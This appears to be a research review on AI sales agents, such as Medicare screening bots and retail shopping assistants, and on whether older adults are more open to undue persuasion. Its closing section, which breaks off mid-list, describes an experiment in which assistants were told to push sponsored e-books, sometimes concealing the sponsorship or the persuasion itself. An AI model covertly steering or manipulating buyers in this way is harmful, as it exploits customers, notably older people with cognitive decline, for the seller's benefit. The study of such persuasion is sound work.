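# AI Sales Agents and the Protection of Older Consumers from Undue Persuasion

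## What is an AI sales agent, and when does lawful selling become undue persuasion?

An AI sales agent is software that a business uses to talk with customers, by voice or text, in order to recommend a lawful product, check whether they qualify for it, or sell it to them. The business that uses the agent is called the deployer, even if another company built the underlying language model. Most of these agents serve shoppers of every age, but some serve mainly older people. The clearest American example is in sales of Medicare plans. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Private insurers sell many Medicare plans, brokers earn commissions on them, and members can change their coverage during a period of about 54 days each autumn. Brokers receive a surge of calls in that period, which is one reason they turned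 to software early.

### The agents an older customer meets

Someone who phones a Medicare broker may now speak first to an AI screening agent, which collects the caller's details, checks basic eligibility, reads out disclosures and transfers the call to a licensed human, who recommends a plan. eHealth (2025), a large online broker, began by using its agent for after-hours calls. *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) reports that the agent had moved from pilot to full-time work by October 2026. ElevenLabs, a maker of synthetic voices, supplies a similar agent to MyPlanAdvocate, another Medicare broker. The screening helps determine whether callers stay on the line and what frame of mind they are in when they reach the person who sells, even though the agent holds no licence, recommends no plan and so arguably does not sell at all.

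Shopping assistants work inside a retailer's app or website. Amazon's assistant, called Rufus until May 2026 and now Alexa for Shopping, tailors its suggestions to each customer's past shopping. Amazon Ads offers advertisers sponsored listings and sponsored prompts in the assistant's conversations. Walmart began running ads in its own assistant, Sparky, in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *A leaked Amazon pitch deck makes the case for Rufus ads*. Sparky can also turn a photograph of a handwritten shopping list into a full cart, and it picks a brand where the list doesn't name one, as Rijo described in *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (2026). When a shopper writes only "coffee", letting the software choose the brand creates an opportunity for steering, which means directing a customer towards the product that the seller prefers, whether or not it suits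 the customer best.

These assistants are also appearing outside online shops. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing "Sponsored Agents", which businesses pay for and people can talk to by clicking an ad in ChatGPT. Someone who came for general advice can then reach a seller's agent in one click and have much the same kind of conversation with it. Amazon has begun taking orders by text message from invited customers, through a phone contact named Alexa Shopping (Rijo, *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, 2026). This may matter for older buyers because texting is now the main way Americans over 50 communicate, according to AARP, the membership organisation for that age group.

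Outbound agents place calls themselves. Regal, the company behind eHealth's agent, advertises this service in *AI Agents for Health & Life Insurance Screening and Enrollment*, for uses ranging from first enrollment calls to calls about missed premium payments. The page does not show how many older people receive these calls. In Medicare, agents and brokers need a person's permission before making contact, a rule the government repeated in autumn 2026, according to *Medicare Warns Seniors to Watch for Fraud During Open Enrollment* (2026).

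Companion devices and chatbots are the most speculative case. People talk to them for company or everyday help, and a business could add offers to those conversations. The closest existing product is Amazon Ads' Alexa+ Agentic Ads, a format that takes a customer from an advertisement to a completed purchase in one conversation with Amazon's home assistant. There is little public evidence of companion products for older people that carry paid offers. The concern is how much people can come to trust such products. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, writing for the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), cited the case of a 76-year-old man with possible cognitive difficulties after a stroke, who was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot that had claimed to be a real person. No sale was involved, but a seller with the same influence over a customer would have an unusual advantage.

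### How many older Americans use AI

In letters of 29 July 2026 to the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft, the same senators put AI use among older adults at 18% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. These AARP figures cover people aged 50 and over, but a reader could easily take them for figures about retirees because the letters give them shortly after a count of Americans over 65. In the newer AARP survey, run in September and October 2025, only 19% of people aged 50 and over used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot.

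*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures with a finer split by age, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. The share of people using AI chatbots rose from 12% in 2024 to 23% among those aged 65 and over, and from 25% to 42% among those aged 50 to 64. Pew changed the wording of its question between the two surveys, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction. In that older group, 7% used a chatbot daily and 1% ever used one for companionship.

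These figures depend heavily on how AI use is defined. *AARP Research Explores AI Awareness and Usage Among Older Adults* (Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative, 2026) notes that AARP has also reported that eight in ten adults over 50 have used "some form of AI". For the sale of goods and insurance, the Pew figures for people over 65 are probably the most useful, although they count people who choose to use a chatbot. The 77% of over-65s who do not use chatbots can still encounter one without choosing to, for example when they ring a broker and get a screening agent. Many of them will have little to compare it with, since Gottfried and colleagues found that only one in five people over 65 had heard a lot about chatbots. Smart speaker ownership gives a rough idea of how far a home device carrying offers could reach. In the Pew survey, 24% of people aged 65 and over had a smart speaker,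 compared with 36% of those aged 50 to 64.

### From informing to fraud

Whether an agent sells fairly depends on what it does with the customer's attention once it has it. Take a widow of 78 who is wondering whether to change her Medicare plan. A seller, human or software, could treat her in any of these ways:

- Informing gives her the facts and leaves the weighing to her. The seller tells her that the plan has no monthly premium and that her cardiologist is outside its network.
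- Ordinary persuasion adds reasons to buy, in the open. She has mentioned her dental bills, and the seller points out that this plan covers dental work.
- Manipulation gets round her judgement instead of addressing it. The seller has heard about her husband's death and remarks that he would have wanted her to settle this today.
- Undue influence is a legal doctrine that lets a person undo a transaction obtained by excessive persuasion or by abuse of a relationship of trust. She has come to rely on one adviser for every decision about money, and he presses her into a costly investment and talks her out of ringing her daughter first.
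- Fraud rests on deceit. A caller pretends to be from Medicare, obtains her Medicare number and enrolls her in a plan without her knowledge.

These categories depend on different criteria, so they don't form a single scale of severity. Fraud depends on whether the seller deceived the buyer, undue influence on the pressure and the relationship between them, and manipulation on how the influence worked in the buyer's mind. One sale can fall under several of them. Of the three wrongs, only manipulation has no settled legal meaning, and philosophers also disagree about how to define it. Undue persuasion is a plain name for selling pressure that a law, or a reasoned ethical standard, treats as excessive. It includes undue influence and at least some manipulation.

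The two ends of the range are fairly easy to police. A regulator can check, for example, whether a caller worked for Medicare. The middle is harder, because the usual legal questions are whether the seller said something false or misleading and whether the buyer agreed. Suppose the seller truthfully tells the widow that the enrollment window closes on 7 December, that many people in her county chose this plan, and that the paperwork takes ten minutes, and she agrees to enroll. She might have agreed anyway, and the plan may suit her. Someone who listened to the recording would struggle to find a sentence that went too far. Banning any mention of deadlines would not solve the problem, because the same reminder keeps other people from missing theirs.

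One common test is whether a tactic would still work if the seller explained it to the buyer. The point about dental cover passes, but the remark about the dead husband fails because few people would be persuaded by it once they knew why the seller had made it. The test is a poor guide to flattery, friendliness and deadlines, which still work on people who know what they are for.

The law has not settled when lawful selling becomes undue persuasion. *Using AI to Influence Consumer Choice* (2024), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Consumer Law*, argues that AI makes it more urgent to have a clear criterion for telling permitted influences from prohibited ones. According to the chapter, current thinking holds on to an ideal of "unencumbered choice" that does not exist in practice, while the law allows many attempts to influence buyers, some subtle and some not. If that is right,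 a workable standard has to identify the particular kinds of influence, or the particular circumstances, that go too far and explain why. Showing that a seller influenced the customer is not enough, because sellers always do.

### How the software differs from a human seller

Human salespeople have long used flattery and deadlines. The most obvious difference with software is its patience, which could really help older customers. A human screener with a queue of calls has a reason to hurry someone who is hunting for a list of medicines, but software has none unless the deployer builds one in. Some deployers did at first: an industry contributor to MedCity News (2025) wrote that early Medicare voice agents concentrated on booking appointments and transferring calls, and missed the need for patience. Patience also helps a seller who keeps pressing after the customer says no. A human eventually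 gives up on a reluctant buyer because the hour could go to someone else, while an extra hour of software costs little.

An agent's memory can also help or harm older customers. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes shopping assistants turning into agents that "track prices, remember preferences, recommend products and eventually make purchases". An agent that keeps a record of the right printer cartridge or the last vitamin order helps someone whose own memory is failing. But the record can also hold much more, and MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent* reports that what people tell Alexa on a speaker at home informs their shopping on Amazon. Good human brokers keep notes on clients too, but those notes rarely draw on everyday conversation at home.

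The scope for testing is probably the difference that matters most for undue persuasion. A deployer can change a line in the script, run it on thousands of calls and keep whichever version does better. *eHealth Gives Callers the Regal Treatment*, in destinationCRM, reports that eHealth's team revised its agent in this way after hearing how callers spoke. When a caller mentions a spouse's death, the agent now offers condolences and the system takes the number off its outreach lists, which is considerate. The team also shortened the long disclaimers and moved them later in the call so that fewer people would hang up, which is harder to judge. A shorter disclaimer is easier to follow, and a caller who hangs up in confusion gets no help, but some people who hang up during a disclaimer may have understood it. A company that counts hang-ups cannot tell the two groups apart, and it will tend to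 keep whatever holds both on the line. The same method could equally find the wording that callers understand best, if the deployer measured comprehension.

An AI sales agent deployed at scale follows the same instructions on every call, even though its wording varies, so a bad instruction reaches every caller at once, and so does its correction. This uniformity can also remove some human failings. ElevenLabs reports that incentives sometimes led human screeners at MyPlanAdvocate to send ineligible callers on to licensed agents, and it presents its software as impartial. ElevenLabs sells that software, and the harm it describes fell mainly on the broker's margins. Still, software that earns no commission lacks a personal incentive to push a caller along, although the deployer that wrote its instructions keeps its own interest.

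Owens and Law (2026) point out in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that the common law requires human agents, such as estate agents and financial advisers, to act in their client's interest and avoid conflicts, but that AI agents have no such duty. They want lawmakers to extend it to them. The comparison is strongest for software that claims to shop on the customer's behalf. It is weaker for an agent that openly speaks for a shop, because its human counterpart, a shop assistant, doesn't owe the buyer that kind of loyalty. But an AI shopping assistant can look like the customer's adviser while it works for the store.

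Human sellers also have knowledge that an AI agent may lack. By April 2026 the head of the federal agency that runs Medicare had suggested using AI to help people compare plans, and Rupe's *Will AI replace Medicare agents?* (2026) collected the responses of insurance agents' associations. Carroll Golden of one association asked whether software is familiar with a client's "family dynamics", or knows whether the client's house will suit them as they age. Her members' livelihoods depend on the answer, but the question is fair. A broker who has known a client for ten years may notice that she has stopped following the conversation, while an AI agent meeting her for the first time has no earlier conversations for comparison.

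Software can also keep a searchable transcript of every conversation. A daughter who wants to know what her mother heard before she signed could read the exact words, if the deployer hands them over. Transcripts are even more useful to a regulator, because undue persuasion may show up only as a pattern. A remark about a dead husband is awkward in one call, but it looks like a tactic if it turns up in four thousand calls, each time just before the offer. An investigator looking into human sellers would have had to piece that pattern together from recordings and memories, whereas the deployer of an AI sales agent already holds the evidence. The deployer can also use the same transcripts to make the next version of the script more persuasive.

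## Are older adults easier to persuade?

Healthy older adults are not clearly easier to persuade than younger people. Those whose memory and thinking have begun to decline probably are, and this can happen before a doctor would diagnose anything. A seller can't easily tell the two groups apart over the phone. Researchers have trouble separating them too, so a finding about "older adults" may depend heavily on who took part in the study. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests of memory and judgement or from research on fraud, and little of it comes from following older people through lawful purchases.

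### What changes in healthy ageing

Some mental abilities weaken with age while others hold steady or grow. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* describes the main loss as a decline in fluid cognition, the ability to process and combine information and use it to solve problems. In research the paper reviews, older people whose processing speed, working memory and memory for events had declined also reported being more susceptible to scams.

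Slower processing and weaker working memory matter at different points in a sales conversation. Slower processing is a handicap when the seller talks fast, but it matters much less if the customer can ask for a repeat as often as she likes, which is an advantage of software. Working memory keeps a few facts in mind while a person uses them. Someone who can compare three insurance plans well on paper may lose track when a voice reads them out, because she has to remember the first premium while she listens to the third.

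Memory for the source of a claim also weakens with age. *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues, 2005) reviews research in which older people were worse at recalling where they had learned something, while their sense of having encountered it before hardly changed. A customer may remember that a supplement is supposed to help arthritis but not whether her doctor or an advertisement told her so.

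Knowledge and experience can make older adults harder to persuade. A woman who has bought insurance for fifty years has heard many sales pitches, and she may know better than her grandson what a deductible is. Brashier (2018), in a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, notes that older adults' accumulated knowledge may protect them from misleading claims, but that they also give undue attention to positive information, which may leave them open to emotional appeals. Experience probably helps less with an unfamiliar product or a new kind of seller. It can also hide poor memory. The older volunteers in Skurnik and colleagues' experiments had larger vocabularies than the younger ones but made more memory errors, so a customer who speaks fluently may not remember the terms of the sale.

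### Opinions over a lifetime

Many people believe that the old are set in their ways, and *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course* (Eaton, Visser and colleagues, 2009) notes that social scientists largely shared this view until recently. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin (1989) tested two versions of it. In one, people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood and become firm soon afterwards. In the other, they gradually grow firmer throughout life. They used American election surveys from 1956 to 1980, which interviewed the same people more than once, to estimate how stable opinions were at each age. Opinions were least stable among people aged 18 to 25. An apparent dip in stability among the oldest people was due to greater random error in their answers.

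Stable opinions are weak evidence of resistance, though, because a person whom nobody argues with will also keep her opinions. Visser and Krosnick (1998), in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, therefore gave people of all ages the same push, in three telephone surveys:

- In 1996, interviewers described an imaginary war to 1,511 Americans and asked whether the United States should use its military. They then asked whether people would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and 46% said they would.
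- In 1986, interviewers asked 1,113 adults in the San Francisco Bay area about four policies on race and answered each reply with a short counterargument.
- In the winter of 1995–96, 505 people in Ohio gave their view of global warming either before or after a set of questions that made them think through its effects. Nobody argued with them.

In all three surveys, openness to change fell from early adulthood into middle age and rose again among the oldest people. In the 1996 survey, it was lowest at about age 60.

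The curve is evidence that persuasion can get easier late in life, but it is a weak basis for a claim about selling. Across the three surveys, the age effects were small (standardised effects of 0.15 for the downward slope and 0.12 for the later upturn). In the 1996 survey, the upturn was only marginally significant, on a lenient one-tailed test. Telling an interviewer that one would change one's mind about a war also carries no financial risk, unlike a purchase.

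Visser and Krosnick's further surveys may explain why resistance to persuasion peaks in middle age. Middle-aged people attached more importance to public issues than younger or older people did, felt more certain about them and believed they knew more. If importance and knowledge make people resist persuasion, an older customer may hold firm on things she still cares about, such as keeping her cardiologist, but be easier to persuade about a product she has never had reason to consider.

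### Repeated claims and forgotten warnings

Sellers repeat themselves, and repetition makes a claim feel familiar. When people have little other information, they tend to take a familiar claim for a true one, which psychologists call the illusion of truth. Skurnik and colleagues tested whether warnings protect people from it. They showed health claims, such as one that aspirin destroys tooth enamel, to 32 young adults at a university and 32 people aged 71 to 86. Each claim stayed on the screen for five seconds before the word "true" or "false" appeared. Participants saw half of the claims once and half three times, always with the label, and tried to recall the labels either half an hour or three days later.

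After half an hour, repetition had helped the older group. They misremembered 28% of the false claims they had seen once as true, compared with 17% of those they had seen three times. After three days, repetition had the opposite effect, and they misremembered 28% of the false claims they had seen once as true, compared with 40% of those they had seen three times. The younger group's error rate after three days fell with repetition, from 24% to 14%. Skurnik and colleagues attribute the older group's errors to forgetting that the claims had been labelled false while still finding them familiar.

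Their second experiment is closer to a sales call. Some of the 51 younger and 31 older participants saw a claim twice with question marks in place of the label, and learned whether it was true only at the third showing. Twenty minutes later, the older adults in this condition mistook 35% of the repeated false claims for true ones, compared with 24% of those they had seen once. The younger adults showed no significant bias of this kind. A caller who hears an attractive claim twice and its qualification once, near the end, is in a similar position. This raises some concern when a broker moves its disclaimers later in the call, as eHealth did, although a disclaimer usually qualifies a claim rather than declaring it false.

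The groups in these experiments were small, and later researchers have mostly not found that warnings backfire. In *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues (2024) showed younger and older adults false headlines once or three times, followed by corrections, and tested their memory about one to three days later. Repeating the false headlines did not make either age group less accurate overall, and it helped them notice and remember the corrections. *COVID-19 myth-busting* reports that Swire and colleagues also found no backfire in older people, and *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes the evidence for this kind of backfire as scarce.

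There is better evidence that corrections wear off sooner in older people. Kemp and colleagues' older participants noticed as many corrections as the younger ones but remembered them less well. When participants of either age forgot a correction, they were more likely to make errors if they had seen the falsehood three times. Kemp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which older adults were less able than middle-aged ones to keep disbelieving a claim after learning that it was false.

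When a seller follows the law, the more likely problem is that a customer remembers a true claim but forgets its limits. She may later remember that the plan covers dental work, but not that it covers only two cleanings a year. She may still feel that she understood the offer, and a transcript would show that the agent had told her everything.

### Trust, emotion and other people's choices

Older people also have a reputation for trusting too easily. *Neural and behavioral bases of age differences in perceptions of trust* (Castle, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2012) tested this with photographs of faces that looked trustworthy, neutral or untrustworthy, based on cues such as insincere smiles and averted eyes. Scientific American's *Why Older Adults Are Too Trusting* gives the sample as 119 adults aged 55 and over and 24 younger adults. The two groups gave similar ratings to the trustworthy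 and neutral faces, but the older adults rated the untrustworthy ones as significantly more trustworthy and approachable than the younger adults did. In brain scans, the anterior insula, a region that supports "gut feelings" about risk, responded more strongly to untrustworthy faces in younger adults than in older adults, whose response was weak. *Age-Related Differences in Amygdala Activation Associated With Face Trustworthiness* later reported a similar age difference in ratings of faces that looked ambiguously untrustworthy.

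These experiments measure how suspicious a face looks, but a dishonest seller may have a pleasant face. They also have little direct relevance to an agent without a face. A warm synthetic voice might make an older person less wary in the same way, but experiments with photographs can't show whether it does.

*The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* comes closer to spoken persuasion. Younger and older adults judged emotional pleas, some of them from murderers who were lying, and could donate money. The older adults were more inclined to believe what they heard, and people with that inclination gave more to the liars. Yet both age groups gave the liars similar amounts, about $31. The paper suggests that unmeasured factors, such as older people's social support or younger people's poor financial knowledge, may have cancelled out the effect of age. Being more inclined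 to believe therefore doesn't always cost older people more money.

Strong emotion seems to weaken judgement at any age. *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud*, a review, cites research in which both older and younger people were more vulnerable to misleading advertisements when they felt strong emotions, and made poor purchases as a result. This is one of the few findings about buying products rather than about crimes, and it gives no reason to single out older customers. It suggests caution about any sales agent that frightens or excites people before naming a price.

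Older adults may be more easily influenced by impatient people than younger adults are. *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence* (Su, Garvert and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 76 adults aged 18 to 36 and 78 aged 60 to 80 chose repeatedly between a small sum today and a larger sum later. The sums ranged from £1 to £20, and the delays lasted up to 90 days. Participants then learned the preferences of two supposed earlier participants, one more impatient than they were and one more patient, both in fact simulated by a computer. When participants made their own choices again, the older adults shifted further towards the impatient person's preferences than the younger adults did, although the two groups had started out equally patient and learned the others' preferences equally well. The shift was larger among older adults who reported stronger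 emotional empathy.

This matters for selling because sellers often tell customers what other people chose. A seller who says that most callers enroll the same day is giving an example of impatience, and the statement may well be true. However, the stakes in the experiment were only a few pounds, and nobody was trying to sell anything.

Other sales techniques may work less well on older people. In *The Attraction Effect in Decision Making*, Koscielniak, Rydzewska and Sedek (2018) point out that researchers often portray older people as very resistant to social and consumer influence. They discuss decoys, inferior options that a seller adds to make a similar but better option look attractive, and on which older adults have outperformed younger ones. In *Is Susceptibility to Default Effects Associated with Age?*, Nolte and Loeckenhoff (2021) observe that older people are also more likely than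 younger people to avoid making a decision. Putting off decisions can protect older customers from a pushy caller, but it can also keep them on a plan that no longer suits them.

### Do older people fall for fraud more often?

Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014) reviewed the research in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence* and did not find that older people are disproportionately victims of consumer fraud, as they probably would be if these weaknesses made healthy older people easy targets. Ross and colleagues accept that changes in thinking and emotion could make older people more vulnerable, but object that psychologists had drawn conclusions about everyday life from laboratory results and may have underestimated the protective factors that come with age. Ross told Infotel (2014) that the laboratory researchers "never actually assess consumer fraud".

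*The Age of Fraud* (Toomey, 2023) found that fewer older than younger respondents went along with scams in roughly the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. It surveyed 364 Americans aged 65 and over and 388 aged 25 to 35 about scams such as offers of early vaccines. In the younger group, 12% had clicked a link, paid money or given personal information, compared with 4% of the older group. Scammers had approached the two groups at similar rates. Among the people approached, 19% of the younger group and 7% of the older group had complied.

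Toomey offers several possible reasons. Public campaigns to warn older people may be working, the mental changes measured in laboratories may matter little in real scams, or the common belief that old people are gullible may come partly from prejudice. His sample may be another reason. He recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, websites where people take surveys and do small tasks for money, and people over 65 who use those sites probably know the internet far better than most people their age.

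The main reply to Ross and to surveys like Toomey's is that older victims under-report. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, explain that older people may not realise they were defrauded, may have forgotten it, or may hide it for fear that others will question their independence. They cite an analysis of 12 studies of fraud against older people, all of which had a moderate to high risk of bias. The National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* describes a 2017 national survey in which about 51,200 adults answered questions on seven types of fraud, but even a survey that large can only count the frauds that people recognise and admit.

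Under-reporting weakens Ross's argument only if older people under-report more than younger people do. Younger victims also feel shame, but forgetting and the fear of losing control of one's own affairs do seem more likely to affect older people. The true gap is therefore probably less favourable to them than Toomey's figures suggest, though the sources here don't show by how much. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* gives estimates that 5% to 17% of people aged 60 and over experience financial exploitation each year, which includes other kinds of exploitation besides fraud.

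*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* reports that older adults lose more money to fraud than other age groups, and that the FBI counted 92,371 older victims in 2021, with losses of $1.7 billion. But larger losses don't prove that older adults are easier to persuade, because people with more savings have more to lose. Repeat victimization is stronger evidence. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* cites a study of fraud victims' responses to scam offers over 20 years, which found that older victims were more likely to fall victim again.

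*Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) reported that researchers had reached no consensus on this question. Some of the disagreement may come from treating age as the cause. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* found that lower cognitive ability was associated with fraud victimisation even among people who were ageing normally, while demographic characteristics and trust were not. *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* found that, regardless of age, people's beliefs about an offer's genuineness, risks and benefits were among the strongest influences on whether they intended to respond. Age is therefore a crude guide for any law or software that would use it to decide who needs protection.

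### When memory and thinking decline

Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that does not yet prevent independent living. In dementia, the decline is severe enough to interfere with daily life. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* (Boyle, Yu and colleagues, 2012) put the number of Americans with mild cognitive impairment at 6 million, when about 40 million were over 65. That is roughly one in seven, so a busy Medicare broker probably speaks to several such people every day.

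Mild cognitive impairment and dementia are both common among the very old. Of the 420 people without dementia whom Boyle and colleagues studied, 86 (about one in five) had mild cognitive impairment. Their average age was 83.5. Yu and colleagues studied 644 people from the same long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area, with an average age of 85.6, and 12.7% of them had dementia. These volunteers were mostly white women with 15 or 16 years of education, and many lived in retirement communities or other housing for older people, so the shares may differ in the country as a whole.

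Boyle and colleagues studied whether cognitive decline affects decisions before it amounts to an impairment. They used earlier test results, covering an average of five and a half years, to calculate how fast each participant's memory and thinking had declined. Participants then answered 12 questions based on tables of health plans and mutual funds. One question, for example, was which fund had the lowest fee, and a harder one was which fund best met an imaginary customer's requirements. Participants also rated five statements about susceptibility to scams, including one about feeling that they always had to answer the phone.

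People whose cognition had declined faster made worse decisions and gave answers that suggested they were more susceptible to scams. A one-standard-deviation faster decline was associated with about the same drop in decision scores as seven extra years of age, and about the same rise in susceptibility as five extra years. Boyle and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when they excluded everyone with mild cognitive impairment, leaving 334 people whom most observers would consider cognitively healthy.

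They conclude that poor decision making results from decline. They measured the decline first, which supports this conclusion, but they tested decisions only once, so some of these people may always have chosen badly. The scam scale is also weaker evidence than the questions on plans and funds, because it relies on self-reports and answers to its five statements were only moderately consistent. Still, other research supports the same conclusion. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging* describes a six-year study in which older people with low awareness of scams were more likely to develop mild cognitive impairment later, even after the researchers adjusted for overall cognitive ability at the time.

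Boyle and colleagues found that the speed of change within a person predicted trouble, and an agent on a first call cannot observe that speed.

Several of the same researchers later tested behaviour directly. In late 2021, Yu and colleagues invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and contacted 644 older people in its name about supposed unusual activity on their Social Security and Medicare files. They sent two letters, emailed those who had given an email address, and had a live agent phone each person up to twice. The participants had joined a study of ageing but did not know this contact was part of it.

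Of the 644 participants, 441 neither answered the phone nor called back. Another 97 spoke to the agent but were sceptical and gave no information. The remaining 106 (16.4%) went along with the agent, and nearly three-quarters of them gave personal information. About 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

The 16.4% figure could understate or overstate how easily older adults are persuaded. Of the 203 people who actually spoke to the agent, just over half went along. But the researchers included people who merely confirmed that they had not changed their account, a natural response to a caller who reports a suspicious change. Yu and colleagues believe their result is an underestimate, since real criminals use the names of real agencies.

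The groups were similar in age, averaging between 85 and 87. Dementia was less common among the sceptics (4%) than among those who complied or those who never engaged (14% each). The sceptics also scored about seven percentage points higher on financial literacy than those who complied. When the researchers excluded people with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant, but those who complied still knew the least about scams. The experiment had no younger participants, so it can't show whether older people comply more often than younger people.

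The risk may not rise steadily as cognition gets worse. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* reports interviews with 50 older adults who had cognitive decline and 51 who did not. Among those with decline, better general cognitive function was associated with greater vulnerability to scams. *Practical judgment in aging* offers tentative support from people with subjective cognitive decline, who notice problems that standard tests do not yet confirm. They scored worse on scam susceptibility than both unimpaired people and those with mild cognitive impairment, but the differences were not statistically significant. However, people who knew the participants rated this group as significantly more socially vulnerable than the unimpaired group.

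*Practical judgment in aging* proposes that this may be because people in the early stages still make complex decisions without supervision. Someone with advanced dementia is more likely to have a relative who opens the post and deals with the insurance. If this is right, vulnerability is highest among people who still shop for themselves, and they are the people a lawful sales agent will meet.

Older adults may also be poor judges of their own condition. *Practical judgment in aging* suggests that slight losses of awareness may contribute to the risk. In Yu and colleagues' study, only 7% of the people who went along with the false agency reported earlier fraud, compared with 13% of the sceptics. That difference may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if some victims never realise they were defrauded. Asking a customer whether she understands is a weak check, because she may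 wrongly believe that she does.

### Loneliness and bereavement

A lonely person has a reason to keep talking to a seller. In *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 934 people whom law enforcement had identified as victims of mass-marketing scams. Their average age was about 75. Lonelier respondents reported more incidents, as did those who answered calls from unknown numbers, talked with telemarketers or opened every piece of mail.

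Yu and colleagues found no such link, as loneliness scores were almost identical among people who ignored the false agency, questioned it or went along with it. The two results are compatible if loneliness mainly affects how often people are in contact with sellers and how long the contact lasts. A lonely person gets little company from a single official-sounding call but much more from a caller who rings every week and asks about her garden, which software can do at almost no cost. DeLiema and colleagues also studied only people who were already victims, so their results are better evidence about who falls victim repeatedly than about who does so for the first time. Past fraud is itself a warning sign. In *Who's at Risk and Why?*, Hu, Andrade and Chen (2025) found that, among 8,151 Chinese adults aged 57 and over, earlier fraud was associated with more exposure to new fraud and with the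 amount of money lost.

The evidence on bereavement is more indirect. Visser and Krosnick suggest that people may hold their opinions less firmly late in life partly because the friends who shared them have died. A widow may likewise have lost the person she used to consult about large purchases. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* describes an experiment in which researchers used automated messages to draw out online scammers. The scammers preferred to deal with an invented older widow rather than younger characters, so they evidently expect widows to be good targets. The experiment could not test whether they are right, because no real widow took part.

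### From scams to lawful sales

Fraud and honest selling use many of the same techniques. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging* cites an analysis of spam emails in which one of the most common techniques was reciprocation, which relies on people's tendency to repay gifts and favors. A free gift or an hour of patient help can create the same sense of obligation in a lawful sale. If age-related decline makes people less able to resist this pressure from a criminal, it probably also makes them less able to resist it from an honest broker.

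Some of what protects people from fraud does not help them deal with a lawful seller. Awareness of scams most clearly distinguished people who went along with the false agency in Yu and colleagues' study from those who did not, but it mostly consists of knowing how to spot an impostor. A careful customer who confirms that a broker is genuine may then relax and listen less critically.

Not answering the phone also protected more than two-thirds of the participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but a customer who calls a broker herself doesn't have that protection. Of the 17 people who called the experiment's fake agency on their own initiative, 12 went along with it, compared with about half of those who answered its calls. The sample is small, and people who call in response to a letter probably half believe it already. Even so, people who call a Medicare broker resemble this group more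 than they resemble those who didn't answer the phone.

Harm is also easier to measure in fraud studies than in research on selling. Fraud researchers can count the people who comply, because nobody benefits from giving a Social Security number to a fake agency. But a customer who gives in to a broker's pressure may end up with a better plan than she had before, so a count of sales doesn't show how many customers the seller harmed. Researchers would have to find out whether the product suited each buyer and whether she would have chosen it without the pressure.

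There is a little evidence on lawful persuasion by AI. In *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication*, people aged 65 and over changed their attitudes more after reading about clinical trials in text written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, than after reading a standard list of questions and answers. However, the overall interaction with age was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for factors such as health literacy and trust.

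Boyle and colleagues' questions about health plans may be the best guide to an ordinary sale, because they involve no lies or pressure. Participants had complete and accurate tables but answered only 3.9 of the 6 health questions correctly on average. Those who had declined faster did worse on the test as a whole. Choosing badly from a table is different from giving in to a salesperson, but someone who can't compare the plans herself has to rely on whoever explains them. An agent could then steer her towards the seller's preferred plan without pressure, by deciding which plans to mention first.

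## How well do AI agents sell, and do buyers notice?

An AI agent can steer shoppers very effectively when instructed to, and most shoppers don't notice. In a large experiment with e-books, showing the seller's preferred titles first made little difference, but telling the assistant to persuade shoppers to choose those titles more than doubled the share who chose one. Figures from eHealth's Medicare calls suggest that AI agents outperform human staff by a much smaller margin, for reasons that may have little to do with persuasion. Neither source compares older buyers with younger ones.

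### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others. Participants who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

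The participants shopped in one of five ways, with about 400 people in each group:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
- Chat placement: an AI assistant showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- Active persuasion: the assistant had instructions to push the sponsored book without revealing that it was sponsored.
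- Persuasion with labels: the assistant pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning beforehand that it would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
- Concealed persuasion: the assistant had instructions to push the sponsored book so subtly that the shopper would not notice.

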